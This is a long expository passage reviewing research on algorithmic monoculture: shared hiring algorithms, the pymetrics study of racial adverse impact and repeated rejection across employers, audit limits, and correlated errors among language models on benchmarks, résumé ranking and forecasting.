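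The general theorem has one condition for each effect. The first is that when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice is still better, on average, than its second. Kleinberg and Raghavan illustrate this with a committee that has ranked the candidates, hired its favourite and now needs one more person. If the condition holds, the committee should make a new ranking of the remaining candidates the next day instead of going down its old list. The second condition is that a firm does better when the competitor that hires before it has a less accurate ranking.

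If both conditions hold, then for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will adopt to their joint loss. The proof starts from the accuracy at which a firm whose competitor uses the algorithm would do equally well with the algorithm or its own recruiter. In the example, this happens when the algorithm's q is about 0.468. If both firms use the algorithm at that accuracy, each does only as well as it would by keeping its recruiter while its competitor used the algorithm, which is worse than if both kept their recruiters. With a slightly more accurate algorithm, both firms will adopt it, but their combined result will still be worse than with two recruiters.

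### How large the loss is

The loss in the example is 0.011, or a quarter of one percent of the total. It occurs only if the algorithm puts Ann first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time, compared with 57.1% for recruiters. Within that range, at q = 0.46, the total would be highest, at 4.505, if one firm used the algorithm and the other a recruiter, but the firm with the recruiter would gain by switching. Below the range, one firm is better off keeping its recruiter, and the total is higher than with two recruiters. Above the range, the shared algorithm is accurate enough to raise the total. At q = 0.3, it puts Ann first 72% of the time and the total is 4.655.

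Kleinberg and Raghavan give an example with a loss of about 4%, using normally distributed errors and three candidates whose values average zero. Measuring value from the average candidate makes any percentage loss look bigger, and on that scale the loss with Ann, Ben and Cara is 2.3%. In another of their examples, with three firms and four candidates, each firm gets 0.551 instead of 0.552. Kleinberg and Raghavan can also construct cases in which the total turns from positive to negative, if some workers can produce less than their wages. They also point out that such small losses would be hard to notice.

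The result does not hold for every kind of random error. In the Mallows model, it holds for any set of candidate values. When each ranking comes from scores with normal errors, the paper proves it only for three candidates. With 15 candidates and Laplace errors, which produce more extreme mistakes, a firm can do better by using the same ranking as its competitor than by using an equally accurate one of its own. In the Plackett–Luce model, which fills a ranking one place at a time by a weighted lottery among the remaining candidates, sharing a ranking makes no difference, because the second place is already filled by a fresh draw.

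All of these errors are random. The recruiters and the algorithm treat two people of equal merit alike, so in the formula b + eᵢ for an adviser's error, the shared lean b is zero. The loss comes entirely from correlated errors, because both firms act on the same eᵢ.

### The same person rejected everywhere

The model measures harm to employers, but critics of monoculture have worried more about applicants. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman made the best-known version of the argument. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2023) summarises their view that a shared algorithm can make the same people lose everywhere, and that at scale this "systemic exclusion" is unfair to them even if the algorithm is accurate overall. An applicant whom one recruiter misjudges can try another firm, where a different recruiter may disagree, but has little chance of a different result if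 every firm uses the same algorithm.

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, turned this worry into a measurement, which they call outcome homogenization:

share of people who fail with every decision-maker ÷ share expected if the decisions were unrelated

If three employers each reject half of all applicants and their decisions are unrelated, 12.5% of applicants will be rejected by all three. If the three use the same algorithm, 50% will be, which is four times as many. Each employer rejects half of its applicants either way, so checking any single employer would not reveal the difference. More than 700 companies, including over 30% of the Fortune 100, used hiring tools from one vendor, HireVue, in 2021, which suggests that this could happen.

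They then tested whether systems that share components fail the same people. In experiments with German credit records and US census data, models trained on the same people's records generally made errors that fell more often on the same people than models trained on different people's records did, although the two sets of models were nearly equal in accuracy. The effect was stronger for individuals than for racial groups, so a check that compared only group averages could miss it.

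Sharing a large pre-trained model had mixed effects. With photographs of celebrities, classifiers built on a shared image model made less homogeneous errors than classifiers trained from scratch, contrary to what Bommasani and colleagues expected. They suggest that the shared model's much larger training set kept the classifiers from picking up quirks of the celebrity data. Shared components therefore only partly explain why errors are homogeneous. The experiments measured wrong predictions rather than lost jobs, and measuring a shared vendor's effect on hiring requires records of real applications.

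Jain and colleagues explain the objection using the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin's idea of a "bottleneck", a narrow place that people must pass through to reach many opportunities. Its severity depends on how many people and opportunities it affects and how strictly it controls them. They use the example of a society in which a single contest at sixteen decides who becomes a warrior, and only warriors live well. Even a fair contest would leave everyone with only one way to succeed, and any flaw in it would affect everyone. The objection is about how many kinds of ability a society rewards, so it would apply even if a shared algorithm did not increase unemployment.

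### A fixed number of jobs

A shared algorithm probably would not leave more people unemployed. Peng and Garg, in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, point out that if firms have a fixed number of jobs and fill them all, the same number of people go without one whichever algorithms the firms use. In the three-candidate example, one person always misses out, and sharing an algorithm only slightly changes who it is. Cara misses out about 60% of the time under either system, while Ann, the best candidate, misses out 11.6% of the time with two recruiters and 12.7% of the time with the shared algorithm.

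In their model, a firm makes an offer to everyone whose score is above a cutoff, and applicants accept the offer they like best. Under polyculture, where firms use different algorithms, an applicant has many chances to score high by luck, so firms have to set a high cutoff to avoid hiring too many people. Under monoculture, each applicant has only one score, and firms lower the cutoff until the jobs are filled. In the example of three employers who each reject half of the applicants, monoculture therefore comes with fewer jobs. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that some people must fail everywhere if candidates outnumber positions.

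Monoculture also has advantages for applicants in this model. Anyone who scores above the common cutoff gets an offer from every firm, so everyone who gets a job gets the one they most wanted. Monoculture also doesn't favor people who can afford to apply widely, whereas under polyculture each extra application is another chance at a lucky score. In US college admissions, students who sent 15 or more applications were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school.

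Monoculture hurts strong applicants, because one bad score can lead every firm to reject them. Peng and Garg prove that with many firms and random errors that are seldom extreme, firms using different algorithms (polyculture) hire almost exactly the best people, while firms sharing one algorithm (monoculture) remain as inaccurate as that algorithm. If extreme errors are common, however, hiring under polyculture becomes essentially random, because the highest scores mostly reflect luck.

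They also simulated hiring with real prediction models, trained on census data to predict income. In Texas, a market with five different models was more accurate than each of the five markets that used only one of them in 47 of 50 trials, but in California it was in only 19 of 50. The advantage of variety thus depends a good deal on the kinds of errors the models make, and the California result suggests that the theorem's assumptions can fail with real data.

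Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, take the point about fixed jobs further and reject the exclusion objection altogether. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper. They argue that an applicant rejected by one firm won't necessarily be rejected by all, even if every firm uses the same ranking. Once the first firm hires the top-ranked applicant, the runner-up becomes the next firm's first choice. They also doubt that passing an automatic screen is worth much to an applicant who still doesn't get the job.

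Another version of the objection is that monoculture leaves the same people jobless year after year. The model's critics reply that any decent algorithm will update its rankings as people gain experience, and that polyculture can also keep rejecting the same person. If one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A, and both reverse their rankings the next year, B gets no job in either year. The example shows that variety does not guarantee turnover, but not how often such repeated rejections happen. An algorithm that misjudges a permanent trait seems more likely to exclude someone for years than a changing series of recruiters.

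The fixed-jobs reply works only where places are limited. Hedden and Raghavan extend it to college admissions and, roughly, to lending, but accept that it fails for something like film awards, where every jury could honour the same actor. Advice has no fixed number of places either, so a model that nudges one voter towards option A does not thereby push another towards B.

### How bad a shared algorithm can get

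Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, prove that firms choosing their rankings selfishly still get at least half of the best possible total value of hires. (This is Robert Kleinberg, while the 2021 paper is by Jon Kleinberg.) The result holds for any number of firms and any mixture of private and shared rankings. It means that the price of anarchy is at most 2, where the price of anarchy is the total value of hires under the best possible choice of rankings divided by the total in the worst equilibrium. An equilibrium is a situation in which no firm would gain by changing its ranking alone.

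The proof compares the people firms hire in the best arrangement with those they hire in an equilibrium. When a firm chooses in the equilibrium, a competitor may already have hired the person the firm would have hired in the best arrangement, in which case that person's value is already part of the equilibrium total. If the person is still available, the firm could expect at least as good a hire by switching to the ranking it uses in the best arrangement. Since it has no reason to switch, it must already be doing that well. Either the people already hired or the people still available account for at least half of the best total, so the equilibrium total must be at least half of the best total.

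Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that monoculture poses no grave risk to overall welfare. But a guarantee of half the best possible total is weak when candidates differ only moderately. In the three-candidate example, half of the best total is 2.25, and even hiring the two weakest candidates, Ben and Cara, would give 3. The guarantee is more useful when a few candidates are worth far more than the rest.

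Their worst case also has little to do with variety. One candidate is worth 1, another is worth almost 1, and a vast number of others are worth nothing. Every firm can choose between two shared algorithms. The first always finds the best candidate but orders everyone else at random, while the second puts both valuable candidates near the top. If every firm used the second, they would hire both. But each firm prefers the first, hoping to pick before the others, and together they usually hire only one of the two. The firms share one algorithm in both outcomes, so the loss comes from choosing the wrong one.

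### When the mistakes lean one way

The guarantee of half depends on a condition about errors: for any two candidates, a ranking must be at least as likely to put them in the right order as in the wrong one, wherever the others stand. Random errors of the usual kinds meet it. A directional lean can break it, because an algorithm that marks down one group may regularly put a slightly better candidate from that group below a slightly worse one from another. Kleinberg and colleagues extend their result to this case. If the wrong order is never more than r times as likely as the right one, the limit becomes:

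price of anarchy ≤ 1 + r²

This is the original 2 when r = 1, 2.21 when r = 1.1, and 5 when r = 2. If nothing limits the errors, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms. Their measure still counts only the total quality of hires, so a lean that swaps one group's members for equally good people from another registers as no loss.

Hedden and Raghavan do consider who loses. Suppose that 90 firms hire one person each from 100 candidates. A single shared algorithm is more likely than 90 different ones to put all of a group's members in the bottom ten. But Hedden and Raghavan argue that the group isn't necessarily safer under polyculture, which can shut people out in other ways. Someone whom all 90 algorithms rank second will get no job if each ranks a different person first.

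They argue that whether monoculture or polyculture is riskier for groups depends on the algorithms. If the rankings are random, the two are equally risky. If every available algorithm puts some group at the bottom, monoculture is certain to exclude a group, while polyculture may not. If no algorithm does, monoculture is safe, but polyculture could still exclude a group by chance. They find none of these assumptions obviously more realistic than the others.

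But a group can lose many jobs without being shut out completely. Suppose 1,000 equally qualified applicants, half from each of two groups, compete for 500 jobs, and the shared algorithm lowers one group's scores by a tenth of a standard deviation. That group gets about 240 jobs and the other 260. The same number of people, 500, still go without a job, and hardly any of the applicants could tell that the lean had affected them. In a market with a million jobs, the same lean would shift about 20,000 jobs from one group to the other. If half the firms instead favored one group and half favored the other by the same amount, each group would get half the jobs on average.

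The fixed number of jobs thus limits how many applicants lose out, but they can still come disproportionately from one group. Whether a shared algorithm would make things worse depends on the biases it replaces. In the American experiment with fictitious applications, employers' biases mostly offset each other for gender but not for race.

Hedden and Raghavan also argue that monoculture has a practical advantage, because discrimination is easier to find and remove when one algorithm produces all the outcomes. They cite the case of Kyle Behm, from a 2016 book by Cathy O'Neil. Firm after firm rejected him before he learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition. Correcting that algorithm would have improved his chances at all of these firms, but until someone did, applying to another firm that used it would not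 have helped him.

### Combining the algorithms

Hedden and Raghavan reject the exclusion objection but accept that monoculture can waste information. They simulated firms hiring from a pool of 1,000 candidates. Each firm's estimate of a candidate was the true value plus a random error half as large as the typical spread of the true values. Firms with separate estimates hired better candidates than firms that shared one estimate of the same quality.

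Their remedy is to combine the separate algorithms into one, for example by averaging their scores, and let every firm use the result. This is still monoculture, since all firms have the same list, but the combined algorithm did better than the separate ones in every simulation. It uses all the firms' estimates for each hiring decision, whereas under polyculture each decision uses only one firm's estimate.

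They think the loss of exploration may be the most compelling objection to monoculture. An algorithm that always picks whoever looks best learns nothing about the people it passes over. If a good candidate has bad luck early on, a shared record can lead every firm to reject them permanently, whereas firms with separate records may give them another chance. They modelled this with a series of people choosing between two options of unknown quality. Over a long enough period, a single shared record was more likely than several separate ones to leave society wrong about which option was better. Random error can then have the same effect as a lasting lean against one option.

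Hiring limits this problem because firms cannot all take the same person and must try others. Separate algorithms still did better than an ordinary shared one in simulations with 100 candidates and 200 rounds of hiring. A combined algorithm made better hires than either and left society about as well informed as the separate algorithms. Large platforms also experiment on purpose by sometimes showing results that do not look best.

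Hedden and Raghavan admit that combining different assessments of candidates may be impractical. One firm might give candidates a personality test while another studies their social media, and a central vendor may not find it worth paying for both. To combine the judgments of human hiring managers, someone would have to ask all of them about every candidate, which defeats the purpose of using an algorithm. They expect competition to help, since a firm that finds good candidates whom the shared algorithm overlooks will profit.

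More fundamentally, combining the algorithms' scores doesn't remove a lean that they all share. Hedden and Raghavan cite research which found that hiring managers overrate attractive candidates and underrate people with non-native accents. An algorithm that learned from those managers' decisions could keep both leans, no matter how many decisions it averaged.

In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) ask how a developer with only one dataset can produce several accurate models that seldom all fail the same person. Many training methods involve random choices, and when those choices cause a mistake about someone, retraining with new ones may avoid it. For a class of stable training methods, they prove that the chance of every model failing that person falls exponentially as the number of models grows.

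Retraining does not help when the mistake comes from the data. Suppose one qualified applicant in 1,000 has a particular unusual background, and the developer has records of 1,000 qualified applicants. There is a 37% chance that the records include nobody with that background, in which case every model trained on them may reject such applicants. With 3,000 records the chance falls to 5%, and with 5,000 to 0.7%. Cohen and colleagues show that in the worst case no training method can avoid this need for more data.

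## Four million job applications screened by one vendor

To find out whether a shared vendor turns the same people away at many employers, researchers need records that follow applicants across employers. A single employer doesn't have such records, and vendors rarely release theirs. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues obtained them for *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games. They describe their study as the first to observe deployed algorithmic hiring decisions across several employers using one vendor. The records cover 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Under the data agreement, pymetrics could have confidential information removed from the paper but could not veto its findings.

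### How a score becomes a recommendation

Applicants play 12 or 16 short games, which measure traits such as appetite for risk, processing speed and altruism. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The model then gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1. Scores above 0.5 are labelled "recommend" and lower scores are labelled "do not recommend". On average, 41.8% of applications scored below 0.5.

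Employers decide what to do with the result, and some ask for finer grades, such as a "highly recommend" tier. Positions drew an average of 2,404 applications each, too many for people to read, so Bommasani and colleagues treat "do not recommend" as a rejection. This assumption is plausible, but the records don't show whom employers interviewed or hired. In earlier research on smaller applicant pools, people ranked in the bottom half still made the shortlist 18% to 31% of the time.

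The 1,746 positions used only 555 models, and 42 of those models were used by more than one employer. Anyone who applied to two employers with the same model got the same score from both, but very few people did. More often the models were separate but built in similar ways. Every position used the same 12 games, and pymetrics reused an applicant's results for 330 days. If someone played badly because she was tired, those results counted against her in every application for most of a year, whereas a bad interview counts with only one employer.

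### Differences between racial groups

US regulators look for adverse impact with the "four-fifths rule". They divide a group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate to get the impact ratio. A ratio below 0.8 can prompt an investigation if the difference is too large to be chance.

Pymetrics passes the four-fifths rule when all applications are counted together. Its models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But US guidelines apply the rule to each job separately, so Bommasani and colleagues repeated the test for every position where at least 30 applicants had stated their race.

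| Group | Recommended, all positions together | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact on the group | Share of the group's applications sent to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

These counts are corrected for running hundreds of tests, some of which would show adverse impact by chance. Without the correction, 136 positions would show adverse impact on Black applicants. If the vendor had recommended every group at the rate of the most-recommended one for the positions in the table, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have gone forward. Adverse impact on women was much rarer, at 1.75% of positions.

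The extent of adverse impact depended on the job. After the correction, 3.1% of the sales positions tested had adverse impact on Black applicants, compared with 16.7% of those in computing and mathematics. *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the authors' summary for Stanford HAI, illustrates how an average can hide such differences. A tool might often recommend Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely for finance jobs, and look fair overall. Black applicants would still have fewer chances in finance, because opposite leans don't cancel out across jobs as they would in a vote count.

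The leans also didn't cancel completely. A gap of 5.8 points between Black and white applicants remains in the total, although some of it may reflect which jobs each group applied for. In the American experiment with fictitious applications, employers called back about 23% of Black applicants and 25% of white ones, a ratio of 0.92. The ratio for the games is close to this, but that doesn't show whether the games are fairer than recruiters, because the fictitious applicants were equally qualified and the real ones may not have been. The study of the games didn't compare them with human screeners, so it can't show that these tools increase racial bias, although Stanford HAI presents it that way.

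The cause of the gaps is unknown. Applicants don't enter a name or race in the games, but people from different groups may play them differently. In an interview by Smith (2026), *Q&A*, co-author Sarah Bana suggests that gameplay acts as a proxy for race. Her example is a balloon-popping game that measures risk tolerance, which may look very different in someone who has known poverty. She also points out that the models learn from each firm's current employees, who she thinks are probably not very diverse.

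The vendor, pymetrics, was trying to prevent such gaps. Wilson et al. (2021), in an audit that pymetrics funded, report that the company abandons a model if it cannot find a version that meets its fairness test. A model that passes could still have adverse impact later if applicants differ from the people in the test data. Only about 40% of applicants stated their race, so many positions had too few applicants of known race to be tested, and Bommasani and colleagues think their figures understate the total.

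### Rejected for every position

About 84% of the applicants applied only once, so the data on repeated rejection come from the other 534,180. Of the 35,712 people who applied to exactly four positions, 10% got no recommendations. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten, and 4% of them, or about 21 people, got none.

As in *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani and colleagues compare these rates with a baseline, the rate expected if the decisions were unrelated. For each person, they multiply together the rejection rates of the positions that he or she applied to, then average the results over everyone who made the same number of applications:

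baseline = average of (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…(1 − sₖ)

Here k is the number of applications, s₁ is the share of all applicants to the first position who were recommended, s₂ is the share for the second, and so on. If 41.8% of applicants are rejected at each of four positions, the baseline is 3.1%. If half are rejected at each, it is 6.3%.

The observed rate was above the baseline for every number of applications, by far too much to be chance. At rejection rates of 41.8% to 50%, about three unrelated decisions would leave 10% of people rejected everywhere. People who applied to four positions therefore had roughly three separate chances.

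That estimate may exaggerate the correlation, because people who find a job after one application usually stop applying, so those who apply four times are more likely to have been rejected. The count is also of positions rather than employers. Employers had 11 positions on average, so some of these people may have applied repeatedly to one company that used the same model each time.

A simulation in the same paper avoids both problems. At the researchers' request, pymetrics ran 495 of its models on 939 randomly chosen applicants, whether or not they had applied for those jobs. No applicant was rejected by every model, and the least successful was recommended by 52. To make the simulation more realistic, Bommasani and colleagues then drew models for each person at random from a smaller pool, averaging about 145 models, that had screened some of the same applicants as the models that actually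 screened that person. It took 25 draws for the chance of being rejected by every model drawn to fall below 0.1%, compared with 10 under the baseline.

By that measure, 25 applications were worth about 10 unrelated ones. This is the study's best evidence that the models' decisions are correlated. It is also good evidence that the vendor did not completely shut anyone out of the market if they could apply widely enough.

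### What the baseline leaves out

The baseline treats all applicants to a position as having the same chance of rejection, although some people are better suited than others to most of the jobs they want. Suppose that half the applicants have a 67% chance of rejection at any position and the other half a 17% chance, and that employers decide separately. The average rejection rate is then 42%, close to the real one, and 10% of those who apply to four positions are rejected by all of them. Four recruiters could produce the same figure without using pymetrics, by noticing the same strengths and weaknesses. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent measure of applicants' quality.

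They defend the baseline with the data from the fictitious applications. Among made-up applicants who applied to two employers, 58.2% heard from neither, close to the 57.7% the baseline predicts. But the experimenters had deliberately made the résumés equally appealing, so recruiters had few differences in quality to notice. Their decisions would look unrelated even if the recruiters were excellent judges of real candidates. The comparison therefore cannot show how human screeners would have treated the people who applied through pymetrics.

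*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) shows how much the choice of baseline can matter when measuring agreement between models. It studies language models answering multiple-choice questions, which earlier research had found to agree more than their accuracy would predict. Some agreement arises simply because certain questions are easy for every model and others are hard for every model. When Jo and colleagues accounted for difficulty, much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can make any pattern of agreement look independent.

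Adjusting for difficulty can also hide a real monoculture. When Jo and colleagues estimated difficulty from OpenAI's models alone, those models seemed unrelated, because any question they all got wrong counted as hard. Their excess agreement reappeared once the estimate included other companies' models. Similarly, if an analyst judged applicants' quality only from pymetrics scores, anyone the company's models wrongly rejected would count as a weak candidate. To tell weak candidates from wrongly rejected ones, the analyst would need assessments of the same people by other vendors or by recruiters.

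### The same errors in other commercial systems

Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, had used the same kind of baseline on tasks with known answers. They examined nine commercial systems, from companies including Google, Amazon and Microsoft, that classified the emotion in faces, the sentiment of texts or the words in spoken commands. On one set of recordings, three systems had error rates of 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2%. If their errors were unrelated, all three would fail on 2.7% of the recordings, but all three failed on 12.9%. Joint failures were more frequent than the baseline in all eleven datasets.

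Difficulty explains some of these shared failures. The systems failed together more often on faces whose emotion people disagreed about, but they also failed together on some that people found easy. Toups and colleagues calculate that for difficulty alone to explain the pattern, roughly a quarter of the items would have to be about 3.5 times as hard as average. Better accuracy did not reduce shared failures much. When Amazon improved its sentiment system, it corrected 78 texts that all three systems had misjudged, but it also began misjudging 78 others that its competitors already got wrong.

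People's errors were correlated as well. On 656 photographs of skin conditions, two dermatologists' judgments coincided even more than two models' did, relative to the baseline. The models' joint failures were 8.2% above the baseline for the darkest skin and 1.5% below it for the lightest, while the dermatologists' results did not vary significantly with skin tone. Two doctors and two models are too few to show much about either group in general, but the result is a reason not to assume that separate human screeners make unrelated mistakes.

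Toups and colleagues prefer the simple baseline because difficulty depends on who is judging, and because someone whom every system fails is harmed whatever the reason. That is a fair point about the harm, but the reason still matters for the remedy. If employers used different vendors, it would help an applicant whom only one vendor's games misjudge, but not one whom every recruiter would reject.

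### How a tool can pass every audit

New York City's Local Law 144 requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools. Harver, which now owns pymetrics, reports in *Understanding Your Assessment* that its tool passed an audit of 2024 data by the firm BABL AI. Black applicants had the highest selection rate, 59.0%, compared with 57.1% for white applicants and 53.9% for Asian applicants. These figures combine the results of all the models and leave out the two-thirds of applicants whose race was unknown. In the earlier data, Black applicants had the lowest rate of the four groups. The tool may have improved since then, or the mix of jobs may have changed, but the combined figures aren't enough to tell which. Harver did not respond to Fortune's (2026) request for comment on the study by Bommasani and colleagues.

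Auditing each position separately would reveal the differences that pooling hides, but it would not detect repeated rejection. Suppose 1,000 people, half of them Black and half white, each apply to the same three employers. Each employer's tool recommends 290 people from each group, so every audit finds an impact ratio of exactly 1. All three employers will reject about 74 of the same people if their tools make unrelated decisions, and 420 if they share one tool.

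Suppose also that the shared tool marks down anyone with a hand tremor, because the tremor slows their play, and that tremors are equally common in both groups. All three employers will reject these applicants and still pass. BABL AI did not examine disability. An employer that did check for it would find the lean in its own results, but would not know that other employers were rejecting the same people.

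### What the authors recommend

Bommasani and colleagues want regulators and auditors to measure adverse impact for each position. But New York's guidance allows a vendor to combine data from many employers, and its worked example seems to combine all the data. Their recommendation has the strongest support in the study, because it follows existing US guidelines and does not depend on the disputed baseline.

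To detect repeated rejection, agencies would need to follow individuals across employers. They cannot do this with the workforce figures that large US companies file each year, because those figures are aggregated and anonymous. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that agencies explore using their investigative powers to obtain vendors' records, or check labor surveys for longer job searches.

They also want agencies to monitor how many employers depend on the same vendors. By May 2023, more than 60% of the Fortune 100 used HireVue, and a HireVue outage could delay hiring at thousands of employers. But market share alone is a poor measure of repeated rejection, because one company's models can differ from each other and different companies' models can reject the same people.

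Finally, they ask legislators to consider requiring vendors to give researchers access, as the European Union does for very large online platforms. They worry that their own findings will make other vendors less willing to share data voluntarily.

Employers could supply some of the missing evidence. In the interview with Smith, Bana advises them to let a random selection of applicants through the first stage, whatever their scores, and see how they do. If those with low scores did as well as the rest, the games would be screening out good candidates. If several employers using the same vendor did this and compared results, they could also learn whether the people rejected everywhere were weak candidates or just bad at the games.

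## Whether a different model or a different user gets a different answer

An applicant who does badly at one vendor's hiring games can apply to an employer that uses another vendor, and someone who distrusts one chatbot can ask a rival company's. If rival models leaned in different directions, their leans would partly cancel out. A shared lean would also weaken if a single model adapted its answers to each user.

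Even if rival models had unrelated leans, they would offset one another much less than a crowd of human advisers does. In the referendum example, one model with a half-point lean moved 5,000 votes out of a million. If the voters divided equally among three models with unrelated half-point leans, the net effect would typically be about 2,900 votes (5,000 ÷ √3). With five models, it would be about 2,200. Only a handful of companies make the leading models, so much of the effect would remain.

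### Choosing the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), mostly on multiple-choice questions, to find out how alike rival models are. Two accurate models often agree because both are right, so they looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two picked the same wrong option.

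| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong option | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

The chance figures assume that a model picks at random among the wrong options. Each HELM question has three wrong options, and questions on the Hugging Face leaderboard usually have nine.

More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. On HELM, when two models of average accuracy from different companies were both wrong, they gave the same answer about 60% of the time. The estimate rises to about 74% if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average. Coming from the same company adds only 2 points. On Hugging Face, the same increase in accuracy adds 5 points, a shared company 7 and a shared architecture 8. Models with different brand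 names may also be the same model. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company has publicly described a connection.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate 60 real résumés against job descriptions, then simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers all used one model, 75% of applicants would get no interviews. When the employers used different models, about 20% got none, compared with 0.3% if the rankings had been unrelated. Five or six models with unrelated rankings would have left about as many applicants without interviews as these 20 did. Some applicants whom every model rejected may have been poor matches for the job. When each employer had one job to fill, employers as a group hired best by using the latest model from each company. Those models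 made more similar errors than models picked at random, but their greater accuracy outweighed this.

### Newer models

Most of the models in that comparison are now old. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 15 newer ones from nine companies, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.46 on a mixture of standard tests and 0.38 on a harder test. The 15 models were equivalent to about two independent ones by the effective-number formula. Errors were nearly as correlated between models from different companies as between models from the same company (0.46 against 0.53 on the mixture, 0.38 against 0.40 on the harder test).

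Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often every model fails at once. Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, ranging from small ones to the leading models of mid-2026, and all 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model built from all the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. Seventeen problems is a small number, and some of these shared failures could be mistakes in the answer key.

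On questions about Colombian law, the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4%, but the models with the right answer were often in the minority.

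### Three forecasters that count as one

The leaderboards test knowledge, whereas people often ask for advice about things that nobody knows yet. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of events on Metaculus, a website where people forecast questions such as whether something will happen by a certain date. All 568 questions already had an outcome. The models' errors correlated at 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini, an average of 0.77. Three forecasters with that correlation are worth

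3/(1 + 2 × 0.77) = 1.18

or about 1.2 independent ones. (Spiro puts the figure at about 1.3.) If the leans of the three models in the referendum example were correlated this strongly, the net effect would typically be 4,600 votes instead of 2,900.

Some models may have seen the outcomes during training, since Spiro ran the test in 2025 on questions from as early as 2019. But the average correlation barely changed, to 0.78, when he left out 154 questions that all three models answered correctly with extreme confidence.

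A more serious problem is that Spiro measures error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose three models have no information about a series of events that each have a 50% chance of happening. Each model forecasts 50%, give or take a random 10 points of its own. All three are about 50 points too low when an event happens and about 50 points too high when it doesn't. Their errors correlate at 0.96, although the models have only their lack of information in common.

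The figure of 1.2 is still a fair measure of how little a user gains by averaging the three forecasts. But it doesn't show that the models make forecasts in similar ways, because part of the correlation comes from events that no one could have predicted. Spiro compares the models' correlation of 0.77 with the 0.1 to 0.3 typically found between human forecasters in earlier research on other questions. A fair comparison would need individual people's forecasts for the same 568 questions.

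### Did human forecasts follow?

Spiro also looked for signs that the models had influenced people, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. For each question, Spiro compared the Metaculus crowd's last forecast before 1 November 2022 with its first forecast after 1 February 2023. The crowd tended to move towards the models' forecasts, with a correlation of 0.20.

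That could have happened without any influence, because news that made an event more likely would have moved both the crowd and the models towards the right answer. Spiro therefore estimated how far the crowd moved towards the models' forecasts after allowing for its movement towards the eventual outcome. The estimate was 2.3% of the distance, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7% to 7.3%, so the true figure could easily be zero.

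An effect of this size would still matter. If the models' forecast is 20 points higher than the crowd's, 2.3% of that distance is about half a point, the same as the model's lean in the referendum example. Spiro calculates that the test had a 23% chance of detecting an effect that small, and that a reliable test would need about 500 questions.

The setting also made it unlikely that chatbots influenced the forecasters. The second forecast came only a few months after the launch, and the three models whose answers Spiro used did not yet exist. Metaculus forecasters also had little reason to copy a chatbot, because the crowd was more accurate. On a score where 0 is perfect and always answering 50% earns 0.25, the crowd scored 0.084 and the best of the three models scored 0.161. People who know less about a subject may defer more, but Spiro's data do not cover them.

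### Hard questions and tempting answers

Differences in question difficulty can make unrelated models look correlated. Suppose two models answer the same 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones. Each gets 10% of the easy questions and 70% of the hard ones wrong, and within each group their errors are unrelated.

| Questions | Each model wrong | Both wrong | Both wrong if unrelated | Error correlation |
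|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 easy | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 100 hard | 70 | 49 | 49 | 0 |
| All 200 | 80 | 50 | 32 | 0.375 |

An analyst who ignored difficulty would report a correlation of 0.375, about the same as Chen's figure for the harder test, but would find a correlation of zero after separating the easy questions from the hard ones.

Kim and colleagues' measure avoids this problem by counting only questions that both models got wrong, but wrong options also differ in how tempting they are. If three-quarters of wrong answers go to one tempting option and the rest divide evenly between the other two, two unrelated models will pick the same wrong option 59% of the time, almost exactly the HELM figure. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike.

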